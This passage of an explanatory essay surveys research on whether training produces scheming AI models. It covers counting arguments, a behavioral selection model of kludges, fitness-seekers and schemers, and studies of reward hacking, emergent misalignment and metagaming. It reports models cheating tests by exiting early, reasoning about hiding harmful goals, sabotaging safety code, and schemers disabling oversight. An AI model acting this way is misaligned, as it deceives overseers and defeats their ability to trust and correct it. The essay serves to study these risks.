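Carlsmith replied that he was reasoning under ignorance and had not claimed that training picks goals uniformly. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Most of us would guess he ate Chinese food. If we then learn that he went golfing last week, in a city with far more movie theaters than golf courses, we have little reason to change our guess about the food. Carlsmith argued that, similarly, networks' ability to generalize counts against scheming only if whatever makes them generalize also makes schemers less likely. A schemer may understand new situations perfectly well and pursue the same unwanted goal in all of them, so it need not be a network that overfits.

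In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others defended counting programs or parameter settings instead of functions. If programs are 100 bits long and a rule takes 20 bits to specify, the other 80 bits can have any values, so 2^80 programs implement the rule. A rule that takes 30 bits has only 2^70, about a thousandth as many. This count favors simple rules and correctly predicts that networks generalize, much like the measurements of random networks by Valle Pérez and colleagues. The comparison with overfitting therefore does not apply to it.

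It's unclear whether schemers are simple. A schemer's goal might take fewer bits to specify than "be helpful in the way people intend", but the schemer also needs extra computation to work out what training rewards and to hide its aims. A bias toward short programs could therefore favor schemers, while a bias toward fast ones disfavors them.

One participant cited CoinRun as evidence against the counting argument. Countless strange rules would fit training data with a few randomly placed coins, but the agents learned to seek the coin. Another participant replied that CoinRun agents can't scheme. An agent that could scheme could collect the coin wherever it lay during training, whatever its goal. A model that wants the coin and one that collects it to avoid being changed could therefore behave the same in training, even on levels varied enough to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right".

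Belrose and Pope are right that a count without weights gives no probability, but their own estimate, that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, needs weights too. They assume that training favors the kind of generalization people want, and this isn't always true, as CoinRun shows. They also mention evidence that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. This would make training less likely to produce a model that behaves well until it notices a subtle sign that it could escape, but they only sketch the evidence. Carlsmith relies on the opposite assumption, that any bias in training against schemers is too weak to outweigh their variety.

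Belrose and Pope also disagree with Carlsmith about what goals are. They regard a goal as a convenient summary of patterns in behavior, so they don't think a network has a separate slot that training could fill with an arbitrary goal. Carlsmith thinks that if models plan toward explicit goals as people do, the idea of a schemer makes sense without such a slot.

### Stating the assumptions openly

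In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed the behavioral selection model to organize these arguments. Mallen explains in a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, that the model concerns cognitive patterns, the parts of a system's processing that drive its actions. Patterns that lead to actions that training reinforces have more influence on the system's behavior in deployment, when people use it.

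The model puts the consequences of an action in causal order. Passing a test, for example, leads to reward, reward leads to influence in deployment, and influence may lead to long-term power. Mallen identifies three kinds of motivation by where in this chain their goals lie:

| Motivation | What it aims at |
|---|---|
| Kludge | A mix of things that led to reward in training, such as passing tests by writing in the expected answers, or flattering the user |
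| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake |
| Schemer | Something that influence in deployment makes possible, such as long-term power |

In their ideal forms, all three behave the same way in training, because each does whatever training reinforces most, but they can behave very differently afterwards. A schemer might disable oversight once it could get away with it, while a kludge probably wouldn't pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently.

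Reinforcement can't distinguish between fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges, so other influences must determine which one training produces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls these influences "implicit priors", which play the same role as inductive bias. The essay suggests that training may favor fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, because a single goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations. A schemer also has to reason that it should seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If that reasoning never affects its actions in training, it may disappear and leave a fitness-seeker.

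Even fitness-seekers with different goals can earn the same reward. One model might care about the reward for a whole task, and another only about the reward that follows its current action. If the grader gives a single reward at the end of the task, the two act alike. But the second model might be less likely to take over, because taking over in one action would be nearly impossible.

Unlike the counting argument, the behavioral selection model shows where people disagree. It doesn't supply the weights, so it can't yet give a probability for any of the three. Mallen also acknowledges that it leaves out how an AI might change its own motivations by reflecting on them, and he thinks such reflection could be the main cause of those motivations.

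The essay on fitness-seekers proposes a test for one type, a model that wants only reward on the current task. Developers could honestly offer the model full control over its own training in an isolated container. A model of this type should set its reward to the maximum, even if this reveals its goal. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and training against failures might just teach it not to.

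### The same cheating under different prompts

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns from reward hacking. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat made the program exit early with a code that the grader counted as success.

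The model learned to cheat, and it also became misaligned in ways the reward had never encouraged. When researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful ones roughly half the time. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

The researchers then changed the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated on over 99% of tasks where it could, but the most effective prompts reduced its misalignment on other tests by 75% to 90%. The grader and the cheating were the same, so neither could explain the difference. A model that cheats against its users' evident wishes may learn to disregard those wishes in general, while one that has permission to cheat is only following instructions. The insecure code experiments had a similar result when the user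 asked for flawed code for a class.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that misalignment rose when models began to reward hack, and did not rise in runs where they never learned to. With inoculation prompts, models that reward hacked scored about the same on misalignment as models that never did. The researchers then tried to get this benefit without the prompt by first training a model on artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model adopted the belief and defended it in debate, but still became misaligned when it learned to reward hack. The prompt's effect therefore can't depend only on what a model says it believes about reward hacking.

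Some fixes may also seem to work only on certain tests. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. A low misalignment score on ordinary test questions is therefore weak evidence about the model's goals in other contexts.

### Tests for reward-seeking in recent models

A model whose goal is to please the grader and one whose goal is to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the task. To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader by training them on artificial documents which stated that it rewarded something other than what users or developers wanted. They then measured how often the models did what the grader supposedly rewarded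 and how often they did what users or developers wanted. Their post about the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives CoinRun as a famous example of the underlying problem. Changing the documents is like moving the coin, except that it changes where the model believes the reward is.

The models' tendency to side with the grader generally rose during reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to reward hack. Its average shift toward the grader's preference was 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

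These results count against a broad reading of Turner's argument, in which reward only strengthens habits about the task. But they don't show that the models want reward for its own sake, because a schemer would also side with the grader, and so might a model that treats the grader's preferences as the best evidence of what its developers want.

The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied o3 and newer OpenAI models. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in the prompt. Metagaming increased during some of the reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests.

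Reasoning about a grader seems to be rare in everyday use. A commenter on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports confirmed cases in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's recent internal use of Codex, its coding tool, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations. The commenter suspects that these are undercounts and that the rates were higher around the time of o3. These figures also cover only what the models wrote down, and a model could act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning one.
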